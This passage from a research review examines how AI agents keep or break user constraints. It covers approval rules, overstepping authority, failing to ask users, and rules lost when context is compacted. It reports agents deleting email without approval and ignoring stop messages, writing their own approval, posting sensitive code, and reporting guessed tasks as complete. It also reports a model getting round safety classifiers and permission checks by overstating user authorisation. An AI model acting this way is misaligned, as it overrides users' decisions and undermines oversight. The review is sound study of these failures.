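3. Routing: the strength of the signal that the probe finds predicts the model's decision, with a correlation of at least 0.30.
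4. Repair: copying activations from a prompt that states the constraint pushes the model towards the right answer where the constraint applies, and has little effect where it doesn't.

The paper defines a conditional activation bottleneck as meeting every requirement except routing, and tests for it in two open models. The probe was 94.5% accurate for Qwen3-14B and 88.0% for GPT-OSS-20B. Both models met the symmetry requirement but not the routing requirement at the layer where the probe was most accurate. Repair multiplied the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by roughly 590 on average in Qwen3-14B, but had almost no effect in GPT-OSS-20B. Because repair is one of the requirements, only Qwen3-14B has the bottleneck as defined, although the paper calls GPT-OSS-20B the "textbook routing failure". The probe's accuracy is also weaker evidence of knowledge than it looks, because a probe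 can separate prompts by differences in wording without detecting the constraint itself.

The behavioural results cover 14 models and 100 scenarios. The table shows accuracy for six of the models when the prerequisite applied but was unstated, when the researchers changed the scenario so that the prerequisite no longer applied, and when they stated the prerequisite.

| Model | Unstated | No longer applies | Stated |
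|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.6% | 60.4% | 92.3% |
| Llama-4 | 79.2% | 50.5% | 92.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.7% | 77.9% | 91.0% |
| Grok 4.2 | 88.3% | 83.5% | 95.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.2% | 79.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 68.6% | 87.2% | 85.7% |

Seven of the 14 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, scored over 10 points lower when the prerequisite no longer applied, which means they often acted on it anyway. The two GPT-OSS models instead neglected it when it did apply.

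Across ten models, prompts that told the model to reason step by step or list preconditions raised average accuracy by only 1 to 4 points where the prerequisite applied, and lowered it by about 38 to 46 points where it didn't. A single judge, Qwen3-32B, graded every answer, so part of this drop may come from how it scores answers that mention an irrelevant prerequisite.

All the constraints in this study are implicit, so applying its findings to explicit conditions such as "if the backup fails, email me" is an inference. All 14 models did better when the prompt stated the prerequisite, so missed triggers may be less common with explicit conditions. But Li and colleagues didn't test a stated prerequisite in scenarios where it no longer applied, so the rate of false triggers is unknown.

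Zhang and colleagues added explicit requests, such as for "a heads-up if I forget", to conversations with GPT-4.1. In scenarios like the one with the cello, needed reminders rose from 57.4% to 100%, but the share of controls without a needless reminder fell from 82.4% to 73.2%. In scenarios about the user's own rules, including if-then rules, needed reminders rose from 96.2% to 99.2%, and the share of controls without a needless reminder stayed at 78.2%. Stating a condition seems to help much more with missed triggers than with false ones.

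### Rules for one part of a reply

Instructions about the form of a reply often apply to parts nested inside other parts. A user might ask for a news brief with a headline of at most 60 characters that includes the words "report" and "policy", followed by three bullet points of at most 15 words each. A checker that searched the whole reply for "report" would pass it even if the word appeared only in a bullet point.

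*IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) uses checkers that first find the part of the reply that a rule covers and then test the rule there. It has 600 prompts, 150 at each of four depths. At depth 0 the constraints apply to the whole reply, and at depth 3 they reach parts nested three levels down. The table shows the percentage of prompts for which a model satisfied every constraint.

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
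|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 63.3 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 48.7 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 kept much accuracy at the deepest level. Both ran with high reasoning effort, while Gemma and Qwen ran as compressed versions on a single graphics card, so the gap between models isn't purely a difference in ability.

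The largest drop came at the first level of nesting. Part of it comes from the scoring, because when a model gets an outer part wrong, the checker also fails everything inside it. GPT-5.5 satisfied 59.8% of individual rules at depth 1 and 66.9% at depth 3. Its whole-prompt score probably kept falling because deeper prompts contain more constraints, and missing any one of them can fail the whole prompt. Gemini 3 Flash's rate on individual rules fell from 43.9% to 7.9%, which Mao and Chen attribute to replies that got the outer structure wrong.

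The checkers test each rule only in the part of the reply where it applies. A model that extended the bullet points' length limit to the brief, keeping every sentence there under 15 words, would lose no marks unless it broke another rule. IFHierBench therefore does not directly measure how often models apply a rule outside its scope.

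## Approval: waiting for the user before acting

An approval constraint is a prohibition that only the user can lift, such as "Don't delete anything until I tell you to." "Do nothing until you have answered" also uses "until", but it isn't an approval constraint because the model lifts the ban itself by answering.

An agent that needs approval has to end its turn, because approval can only come in a user message. Nothing the agent writes itself counts as approval, including "I'll take that as a yes". If the user never replies, the agent should never delete anything, however long it has waited. The agent also has to keep the ban on acting without approval in its context. The ban can be lost when software summarises a long history, as with the deleted inbox in the next section.

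### One approval or one for each action

"Don't send anything until I tell you to" requires the user's approval only once, while "Show me each draft before sending" requires it for every email. Suppose the agent shows the user a draft of an email to a client, and the user replies "go ahead". The agent may send that email under either instruction, but under the second it must get approval again before sending another.

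| What the agent does next | "Don't send anything until I tell you to" | "Show me each draft before sending" |
|---|---|---|
| Sends draft A | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Sends draft A, then writes and sends draft B | Satisfied | Violated |
| Changes the price in draft A, then sends it | Satisfied | Violated |

The middle column covers only the wording of the rule. A sensible agent wouldn't change a price the user had just read, even after a general release.

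An agent told to "show me each draft before sending" should end its turn after each draft, because the user presumably wants a chance to object, even though the instruction doesn't literally require approval.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) describes customer-service software that requires the customer's approval before an agent acts. The software, not the model, writes the confirmation request, using the exact action the agent has proposed and the current records. If the customer replies "CONFIRM", the agent may carry out that action once. If the action or its consequences change, the software has to ask again.

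### What counts as approval

Most users don't type "CONFIRM", so the agent has to interpret their replies in light of what it last asked. "Looks good" is approval if the agent asked "Shall I send this?" but probably not if it follows a list of sorted files. As in the folder clean-up, "continue" lifts a ban only if the agent had just asked about the banned action and nothing else. An agent can avoid much of this ambiguity by asking about one action at a time.

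A user's silence doesn't count as approval. A user who wants the model to act without a further reply can write "send it at five unless I object", but that instruction gives permission in advance, which the user can withdraw by objecting.

If an agent proposes to delete ten files and the user replies "yes, the first one", the ban still protects the other nine. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a similar rule for a simulated user, which had to split each message from the agent into separate proposals and explicitly refuse the unauthorised ones, so that agreeing to one never implied consent to another. Real users are less careful and may reply "sure" to a message with two proposals. If either proposal is irreversible, the agent should check which one the user meant.

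A user who answers a question about an action hasn't authorised it either. In an example from *Authorization Closure Graph*, a customer gives a reason for a cancellation. The reason helps the agent determine whether the shop's policy allows the cancellation, but the customer still has to approve it.

A user can also approve several harmless steps that together do something the user has forbidden. Suppose a user tells an agent not to share the client list outside the company. The agent asks to copy the list into a project folder, and an hour later asks to invite a contractor to that folder. The user might approve both steps without seeing the connection. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) recommends that an approval request quote the original restriction word for word and name the exact tool, file and recipient. The request should also state the combined effect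 of the new action and the earlier ones, with links to the evidence. Conventional approval prompts include only some of this information, usually an incomplete description of the next action.

### A request that matches two bookings

A user can also ask for an action on a false assumption. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a standard for such cases. An agent may act only if every claim on which the action relies meets at least one of these conditions before the user loses the chance to object:

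- Settled: what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true.
- Resolved: the agent has asked the user about the claim, and the user has either decided it in favour of the action or explicitly authorised the action anyway.
- Disclosed: the agent has told the user about the claim while the action can still be undone.

In their main example, a user asks an agent to "cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva", which implies that only one reservation matches. The search returns reservation FR-5113 but reports two matches in total.

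Let σ be the set of situations consistent with everything the agent has observed, and φ the set of situations in which only one reservation fits. The claim that only one reservation fits is settled if σ ⊆ φ, meaning it is true in every situation the agent hasn't ruled out. Before the search, σ includes situations with one matching reservation and others with two. The search finds two, which rules out every situation with only one, so σ and φ no longer overlap and the claim is false.

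The agent can open the second reservation, FR-5832, but if both fit the description equally well, it still can't tell which one the user meant and should ask. A reply such as "FR-5832" settles which reservation to cancel. If cancellations were reversible, the agent could instead cancel FR-5113 and immediately tell the user about the other match. But under an explicit approval constraint such as "don't cancel anything until I confirm", the agent can't cancel first and explain afterwards, even if the airline can restore the booking.

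Zhao and colleagues tested 36 earlier agents and three of the newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on 16 kinds of request like this one. The table shows how often they carried out an irreversible action without asking.

| What the search returned | Earlier agents, average | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 96–100% |
| One of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |
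| One of two matches, with the limit mentioned only in the tool's description | 84% | 38–81% |
| One of two matches, with a note that others may exist | 79% | 3–14% |
| One of two matches, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% |

Many of the earlier agents went ahead even though the result included a count of two. Most could report that count when asked about it separately, so they had the information but didn't use it. The newest models always opened the second record and then did not go ahead.

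No model could have done well in the second row. If every permitted lookup gives the same results whether there are one or two matches, an agent must act equally often in both cases until it asks a question. More cautious prompts don't change this, because they give the agent no way to detect a hidden second match. When the researchers told earlier agents to act only within what the user's words authorised, their average rate of acting with a count of two fell from 54% to 9%. But for most of them, legitimate actions on a single match also fell by more than 20 percentage points.

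Making actions reversible didn't lead to much disclosure. In a test that gave 13 earlier agents an undo tool, those that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve agents acted after seeing a count of two, and 11 of them told the user about the other record in at most half of those runs.

Asking the user helps only if the answer can distinguish the records. Zhao and colleagues also added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a retail benchmark. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest models did so in about a fifth. The newest models made 14 of these changes after questioning whether they had the right account, ten of them after an answer that fit both customers. A lookup that required a matching street address prevented these errors when the user knew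 the address and gave it truthfully, and agents completed about as many tasks as when only one customer had that name and postcode.

### Going beyond what the user authorised

Agents often do more than the user authorised. Zhang and colleagues measure this with AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks, each with an instruction, completion criteria and a list of actions that the instruction doesn't authorise. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a compilation error and consult a forum. One agent found the fix, but it also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code.

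The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3, each at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses. Of the 6,864 runs across these 24 configurations, 19.2% included an unauthorised action. Rates by configuration ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, both with high effort in OpenAI's harness.

These rates are useful for comparing models and conditions, but they don't estimate how often agents overstep in everyday use. The researchers started from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their authority and built some pressure to overstep into every task.

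Across the 24 configurations, the correlation between completing tasks and acting without authorisation was zero. Configurations that completed 93–97% of tasks had violation rates from 10.5% to 26.6%, the full range observed. More reasoning barely changed the violation rate overall, which was 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

Agents exceeded their authority more often under ordinary pressures than under attack. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, the violation rate was 23.5% under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut, and 17.6% when an attacker had planted instructions or forged an approval. This is possibly because developers train models to resist planted instructions, while a shortcut looks like part of the task. Protection against prompt injection isn't enough to keep an agent within its authority.

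Agents that consulted the user before completing the task overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. This doesn't prove that asking caused the difference, since runs in which an agent asks may differ in other ways. In 214 of the 313 runs in which an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it asked its first question only after its first unauthorised action.

AuthorizationBench mostly tests whether agents infer limits that nobody stated, because the researchers excluded any text that would reveal which action was off limits. It therefore provides little evidence about whether they obey an instruction like "don't act until I tell you to".

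*SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested explicit rules in simulated bookings with 17 open-weight models, mostly with reasoning switched off. The user's standing instructions named two personal details that the agent had to ask about before sharing. Agents shared such a detail without asking in 22% of ordinary episodes. A simple program that never asked did so in 38%, so the models skipped the question in more than half of the cases where it mattered. In another version, a note in the agent's memory said that the user was undecided about a requirement and added "Ask me before you book one." Agents asked in only 46% of those episodes, with individual models ranging from 13% to 92%.

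Developers' own reports cover stronger models but give less detail. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that the model went beyond the user's intent in coding tasks more often than GPT-5.5, though absolute rates remained low. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra reversed this trend, receiving roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra was also significantly less likely to take actions such as unauthorised transactions in tests of browsing and office work.

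Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 is less likely than its previous models to ignore explicit constraints, but accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic also found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. An agent that overstates its authorisation is inventing the approval it should have waited for, so anyone checking an approval should read the user's message rather than the agent's account of it.

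These cases, together with a few in which the model launched other agents with permission checks disabled, made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions. This is compatible with the 19.2% in AuthorizationBench because Anthropic counted only the cases its monitoring caught, out of all monitored completions, most of which probably gave the model no reason to overstep.

### Agents that never ask

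A user can approve an action only if the agent pauses before taking it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that agents at the time typically ran a task from start to finish and let the user inspect only the result, which is too late to stop an action such as sending an email.

In *MultiVerse*, Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer agents consult the user when they need to. In one example, a woman asks an agent to reschedule dinner with her husband, but her preferred time isn't in any of her apps. The agents had instructions to search the apps first and ask for anything they couldn't find. The researchers ran 100 such tasks three times with each of 12 models in five harnesses.

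In 29.5% of attempts, the agent finished without receiving a reply from the user. Only 4.7% of those attempts succeeded, usually because the agent guessed correctly or the apps contained a hint about the answer. When the user replied, 50.5% succeeded. The share of attempts with a reply ranged from 47.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 96.2% for GPT-6 Astra. The annotators designed the tasks so that asking was the hard part, so failures to ask are probably less common in ordinary work.

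Even an agent that contacts the user may not ask for the information it needs. Claude Fable 5 asked for the missing information in 22 of 30 reviewed opening messages. In some of the others, it reported that the task was complete after guessing the value. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 tool calls in a harness called OpenClaw, searching for something that only the user knew, whereas in the plain harness it asked the user.

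MultiVerse doesn't directly measure whether agents obey approval constraints, because these agents needed information rather than permission. But an agent that needs either one must recognise that only the user can provide it. Training can make agents less likely to do this. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with simulated users who described their needs incompletely, and afterwards observed agents acting without confirmation.

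### The cost of asking too often

An agent could satisfy every approval constraint by asking before each step, but a user who has to approve every step might as well do the task themselves, and may start approving requests without reading them.

Liu therefore works out in advance which questions each booking requires, then counts needless questions as well as missing ones. A question is necessary only if the user's preference is open, a required personal detail needs consent, or the price exceeds what the agent may spend alone. An episode succeeds only if the agent makes the right booking, respects the user's limits on data and spending, and reports truthfully. The table compares some of the models with two simple programs that show what is possible.

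| Agent | Successful episodes | Necessary questions asked | Needless questions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that asks only when necessary | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Program that always asks | 100% | 100% | 2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 82% | 82% | 0.03 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53% | 70% | 0.17 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 33% | 66% | 2.44 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 12% | 23% | 2.84 |

The programs show that an agent faces a trade-off if it can't tell which questions matter, because it can be safe only by asking about everything. The models didn't face this trade-off in the same way. GLM-4.7-Flash asked more needless questions than the program that always asks, but still missed a third of the necessary ones. Across all 17 models, those with higher success rates tended to ask fewer needless questions (a rank correlation of −0.67). Very small models that repeat the same question in a loop account for part of this correlation,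 but it was still −0.61 without the two worst cases.

Telling an agent to ask more often is a crude fix. Liu used a prompt to encourage two models to ask when unsure, and success rose by three or four percentage points, which could have been chance. It is better to improve the agent's judgement about which questions are necessary, but that depends partly on the user. Some people want to approve every calendar change, while others find even one confirmation irritating.

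In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can learn such preferences over time. They built four simulated users, based on television characters with the names removed, and gave each one 14 kinds of preference about how the agent should behave, including when to act alone and how to ask for missing information. The preferences could differ between work and personal life. The users revealed them only by reacting to what the agent did, over 99 sessions spanning four simulated months. Five of each user's preferences changed during that period.

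Without memory, agents chose the preferred behaviour 49.6% of the time, barely above the 45.2% expected from random choice. Three systems that search stored memories for relevant passages did no better, at about 50%. They tended to retrieve what had happened in earlier sessions rather than how the user wanted the agent to behave. A plain file of notes that the agent read in full raised the figure to 59.2%.

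The file didn't help agents distinguish a user's work preferences from their personal ones. When the two differed, agents with the file chose correctly in both settings in only 14.4% of cases, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory. An agent that has learned to act without asking at work might therefore also message the user's family without asking. Even with the file, agents chose correctly both before and after a preference changed in only 25.4% of cases.

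When Li and colleagues gave the agents the current preference directly, the agents selected it almost every time. A user who cares about approval should therefore state the rule and where it applies, rather than expect the agent to infer it from earlier complaints. Even then, the agent may not act on the rule. Some agents correctly selected the preference that they ask about missing details, but still asked too little and filled the gaps with assumptions.

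## Loss of instructions when a long history is summarised

In most of the persistence experiments, models broke rules that were still in the text they read. Compaction, which replaces a long history with a short summary, can remove a rule from that text.

### How compaction works

The harness keeps count of the tokens in the conversation. When the count reaches a set share of the context window, the harness has a model, usually the one doing the task, write a summary. The summary then replaces the history, and the agent continues from it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the trigger as

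ℓ(H) ≥ αL

where ℓ(H) is the length of the history in tokens, L is the size of the window and α is the chosen share. With a window of 128,000 tokens and α set to 0.8, compaction starts at about 100,000 tokens.

Some harnesses summarise only the older part of the history. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the agent keeps recent messages intact and the full history on disk. Inspect, a testing framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also keeps every message in its records. A person reviewing the trace can therefore still find a rule that the agent could no longer see.

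The summary depends on the prompt that requests it. Wang and colleagues reproduce two such prompts. Anthropic's default prompt asks for anything that would help continue the task, such as its state and next steps, and doesn't mention constraints. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, has seven fixed headings, including one for constraints and preferences.

The summaries are also very short. Histories of 100,000 tokens shrank to about 350 to 860 tokens, and histories of 10,000 tokens produced summaries of nearly the same size. The summary of a longer history therefore has to cover far more material in about the same space, which leaves less room for any one rule.

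The goal, the progress so far and the next step are strong candidates for space in a summary because the agent can't continue without them, but it can continue without a rule such as a ban on deletion. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) suggests that summaries drop rules because the agent needs them "only to continue correctly". Also, when the agent has obeyed a prohibition, there is no event for the summary to report.

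Keeping a rule in the summary doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, and an agent may comply with a rule the summary left out only because it had no reason to do the forbidden thing.

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, posted on X that OpenClaw had started deleting her email without permission. Ahmed (2026) wrote that the post had close to 10 million views in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*.

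Willison (2026) reproduced the post with a description of its screenshot, in which the agent is running commands to trash everything in the inbox from before February 15 that isn't on its "keep list". At 6:00 PM Yue asks what it is doing. She writes "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the commands continue. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

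Yue had told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Yue's own explanation is that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction in the process.

That explanation is plausible, but the screenshot can't confirm it because it doesn't show the summary. Compaction may also not be the only cause. Yue said, in replies quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but might have missed something. The agent later admitted that it had violated her instruction, but this is weak evidence of what was in its context at the time. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's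 AI Alignment director*, Yue asked it what had happened given her orders not to act, which would have told it about the rule again.

Losing the original instruction can't explain why the agent ignored three new messages. Part of the reason may be that OpenClaw's harness recognises certain phrases as stop commands, and Yue's wording wasn't all on the list. According to the release notes, version 2026.2.24, from about the time of the incident, added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that", so the earlier version may have treated two of her messages as normal chat.

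### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues built a test based on the incident. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025, an inbox of 460 emails totalling about 157,000 tokens. The user asked it to review the whole inbox and suggest deletions, but said "don't act until I tell you to". In scripted replies, the user told the agent to keep going but never approved a deletion. The harness compacted the history once, at 100,000 tokens, using the Pi prompt.

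The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted at least one email in 30 of 100 sessions. GPT-5.4 judged whether each summary still contained the rule.

| Rule in the summary | Sessions | Sessions with a deletion | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 75 | 28 | 37% |
| Kept | 25 | 2 | 8% |
| All | 100 | 30 | 30% |

Deletions were more than four times as common when the summary had lost the rule. But the evidence is weaker than 100 sessions would suggest, because the researchers made only 20 summaries and continued each one five times, with differently worded messages such as "Continue." Five of the summaries kept the rule and 15 lost it.

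In 47 of the 75 sessions without the rule, the agent deleted nothing. The user had asked only for suggestions, so a summary that preserved this part of the request gave the agent little reason to delete. In one session where the agent did delete emails, the summary had dropped the rule and changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails.

The researchers also continued the same summaries with the rule restated in the first new message. Deletions fell to 13 sessions in 100. In one of these, the agent wrote its own apparent approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool, and went on to delete eight emails. Because restating the rule did not prevent these deletions, a summary that misdescribes the task may also make the agent more likely to delete emails.

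### How often summaries keep a rule

To measure retention more widely, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 standing instructions, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf". They inserted each one into the first user message of 50 long histories from each of three sources: chats, agents using tools, and research tasks. This gave 750 cases per source for most methods. The table shows how often the summary kept the instruction.

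| Summarising model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

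On average, compaction retained 17% of instructions in the paper's tests. That average includes two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary, one of which keeps only the last five turns. Both retained almost nothing. Retention averaged about 23% across the six rows above, and about 9% across the four with open models. Results ranged from 0% to 98%, so the choice of model, prompt and history matters much more than any average.

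The chats were the hardest source, perhaps because each history joined about 128 separate conversations. A summariser might treat a rule given in the first conversation as applying only to that conversation, even though the user had written "For the rest of this session".

Retention also depended on where the rule was and how the user phrased it:

- **Length.** In the tool-use histories, retention was around 90% at 10,000 tokens and fell as they grew longer.
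- **Position.** With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, summaries of tool-use histories kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. This is bad news for rules that users set at the start of a job.
- **Wording.** With the Anthropic prompt, the same model kept 9.1% of plainly worded rules and 22.0% of those introduced with "This is an important constraint:". Also specifying that the rule applied for the rest of the session raised this only to 24.1%.
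- **Repetition.** Repeating a rule up to about ten times helped a lot, but there was little further gain after 30.

The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests. No method kept more than 28.6% of them. Keeping the last five turns retained 17.5%, a higher share than for the inserted rules, because agents sometimes restated a constraint as they worked.

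### From a lost rule to a broken one

To test compliance, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a request designed to make it break the rule. In one version, the model could reply freely and call tools, and a judge assessed whether it followed six of the 15 instructions.

| What the model read before the request | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| Full history, rule never given | 27.8% |
| Full history, including the rule | 73.4% |
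| Summary of the history that included the rule | 31.8% |
| Summary, with the rule added at the end | 99.7% |

Some replies comply by chance, so the researchers calculate effective retention, the share of the possible improvement over chance that remains after compaction. Here it is (31.8 − 27.8) / (99.7 − 27.8), or about 6%.

In the last row, the model complied more often when the rule followed a summary than when it was far back in the full history. In a multiple-choice version, Qwen3-30B complied 99.9% of the time when the rule followed a summary, but only 45.7% when the rule was in the full history, barely above the 44.5% without the rule. Compaction could therefore improve compliance if harnesses reliably carried the rules over.

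Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested newer models on nine rules, each followed by a request to break it. Five were arbitrary company policies, such as sending email only within the company. The other four were safety norms that models tend to respect anyway, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. With the rule in the full history, none of the seven models broke it. The table shows how often they took the forbidden action in the other two conditions, with 27 runs per cell.

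| Model | Rule never given | Rule given, then history compacted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| All | 47% | 30% |

These rates come from deliberately harsh compaction. When Chen cut the word limit for summaries from 300 to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. Repeated compaction raised the violation rate further, to 78% after four rounds.

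The results nevertheless give strong evidence that losing the rule causes the violations. In a sample of 81 compacted histories, agents broke 40% of the 63 rules that the summaries had dropped and none of the 18 that the summaries had kept. Chen also edited summaries by hand for GLM-5.1. A summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of runs, and restoring the rule to that summary brought the rate back to zero.

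Chen then had one model write the summary and another act on it. With GLM-5.1's summaries, every agent had a violation rate of 7–13%. With DeepSeek's summaries, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 53% of runs, so its perfect score in the table is largely due to the summaries it writes for itself. Chen concludes that the summariser causes the failure, not the agent. This slightly overstates the result, because the agent also affected the violation rate, which with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% for Claude to 93% for DeepSeek.

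Compaction, or summarising the history, raised violations of company policies by 50 percentage points but violations of safety norms by only 6. Models learn in training to protect social security numbers, but only an instruction gives them a reason to send reports through a particular channel. A ban on deleting old newsletters is more like the company policies, since deleting them is a normal part of cleaning an inbox.

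### Why ordinary benchmarks miss the loss

Salle and colleagues studied stronger models on long tasks: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs and training small language models. They set the harness to compact the history at different thresholds, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed, even though GPT-5.4's history was compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse at reproducing research papers when compaction happened earlier, scoring 0.38 at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upwards.

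The summaries omitted more rules as a run went on. The program-building task had three rules: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary in a run omitted 0.92 of these and the tenth omitted 1.93, even though the summarising prompt included an explicit instruction to keep constraints that should persist. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6.

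Losses accumulate because each summary is based on the previous one and nothing restores a dropped rule. They accumulate more slowly than they would if each compaction independently dropped 31% of the remaining rules, as the first did. At that rate, about 2% of the rules would remain after ten compactions (0.69¹⁰), but about 36% remained. Some models evidently keep copying a rule from one summary to the next.

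These benchmarks don't detect the loss of instructions because they set a fixed goal, involve no further user input and let the agent save its work to disk. After compaction, an agent can reread its code to find out what it has built, but the code won't contain an instruction such as "don't use the internet". The score also depends mainly on the finished work, so an agent loses few or no points for forgetting instructions about how to do it.

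When Salle and colleagues scored every run that broke a rule as zero, scores fell as compactions accumulated. Runs with no compaction were 0.03 below the average for their task, and those with 32 or more were 0.28 below. But runs with more compactions are also longer, which gives the agent more opportunities to break a rule.

Real coding sessions show the same bias in what summaries keep. Among 269 user constraints extracted from 44 sessions with at least one compaction, the next summary dropped 6.2% of feature requirements (such as "add this button"), 35.9% of instructions about how to work (such as "pause for review between phases"), and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone.

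Overall, these summaries kept 81% of constraints, far more than the 17% in Wang and colleagues' tests, but the two figures measure different things. The coding sessions include many feature requirements, which a summary needs anyway, and the judge counted a constraint as kept even if the summary only implied it. Wang and colleagues inserted unrelated rules at the start of very long histories and required the summary to state them. The 81% is probably closer to everyday coding, but it covers all types of constraint, and the summaries lost more than a third of the instructions about how to work.

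It is less clear how often this loss leads to harm. In the coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped constraints that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). On the program-building task, they broke a dropped rule before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases and a preserved one in 0.3%. Both differences could be due to chance. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations came before its first compaction, so forgetting can't have caused them.

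This is consistent with Chen's much larger effect, because Chen followed every compaction with a request to do the forbidden thing, whereas half of the constraints dropped in the coding sessions never became relevant again. Losing a rule does no damage until the agent has a reason to break it, and in an inbox clean-up the next email can provide one.

### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is for the user to restate the rule after compaction. In the inbox experiment, this more than halved the number of sessions with deletions, but the user has to know that compaction has happened. Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction* describes a command that compacts the history on demand and another that displays the latest summary word for word. With these, a user could compact before a risky step, check the summary for the rule, and restate it if it is missing.

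A better summarising prompt also helps, though most constraints are still lost. When Wang and colleagues added a request to preserve every continuing constraint, retention on the chats rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% for Qwen3-30B.

Pinning avoids relying on the summary by having the harness store the rule separately and reinsert it word for word after every compaction. In Chen's tests, this cut violations to zero for all seven models and added only about 47 tokens. It also didn't make agents too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions with the pinned rule, compared with 90% with the rule in the full history. But pinning only ensures that the rule stays in context, and agents can still break it. In the inbox experiment, the 13 sessions with deletions still had the rule after the summary.

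Someone also has to decide what to pin. An OpenClaw code change, *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context sections configurable*, lets users choose which sections of an instruction file the harness reinserts after compaction, with "Session Startup" and "Red Lines" as the defaults. This protects a rule written in the chosen sections, but not one typed into the chat, as Yue's was.

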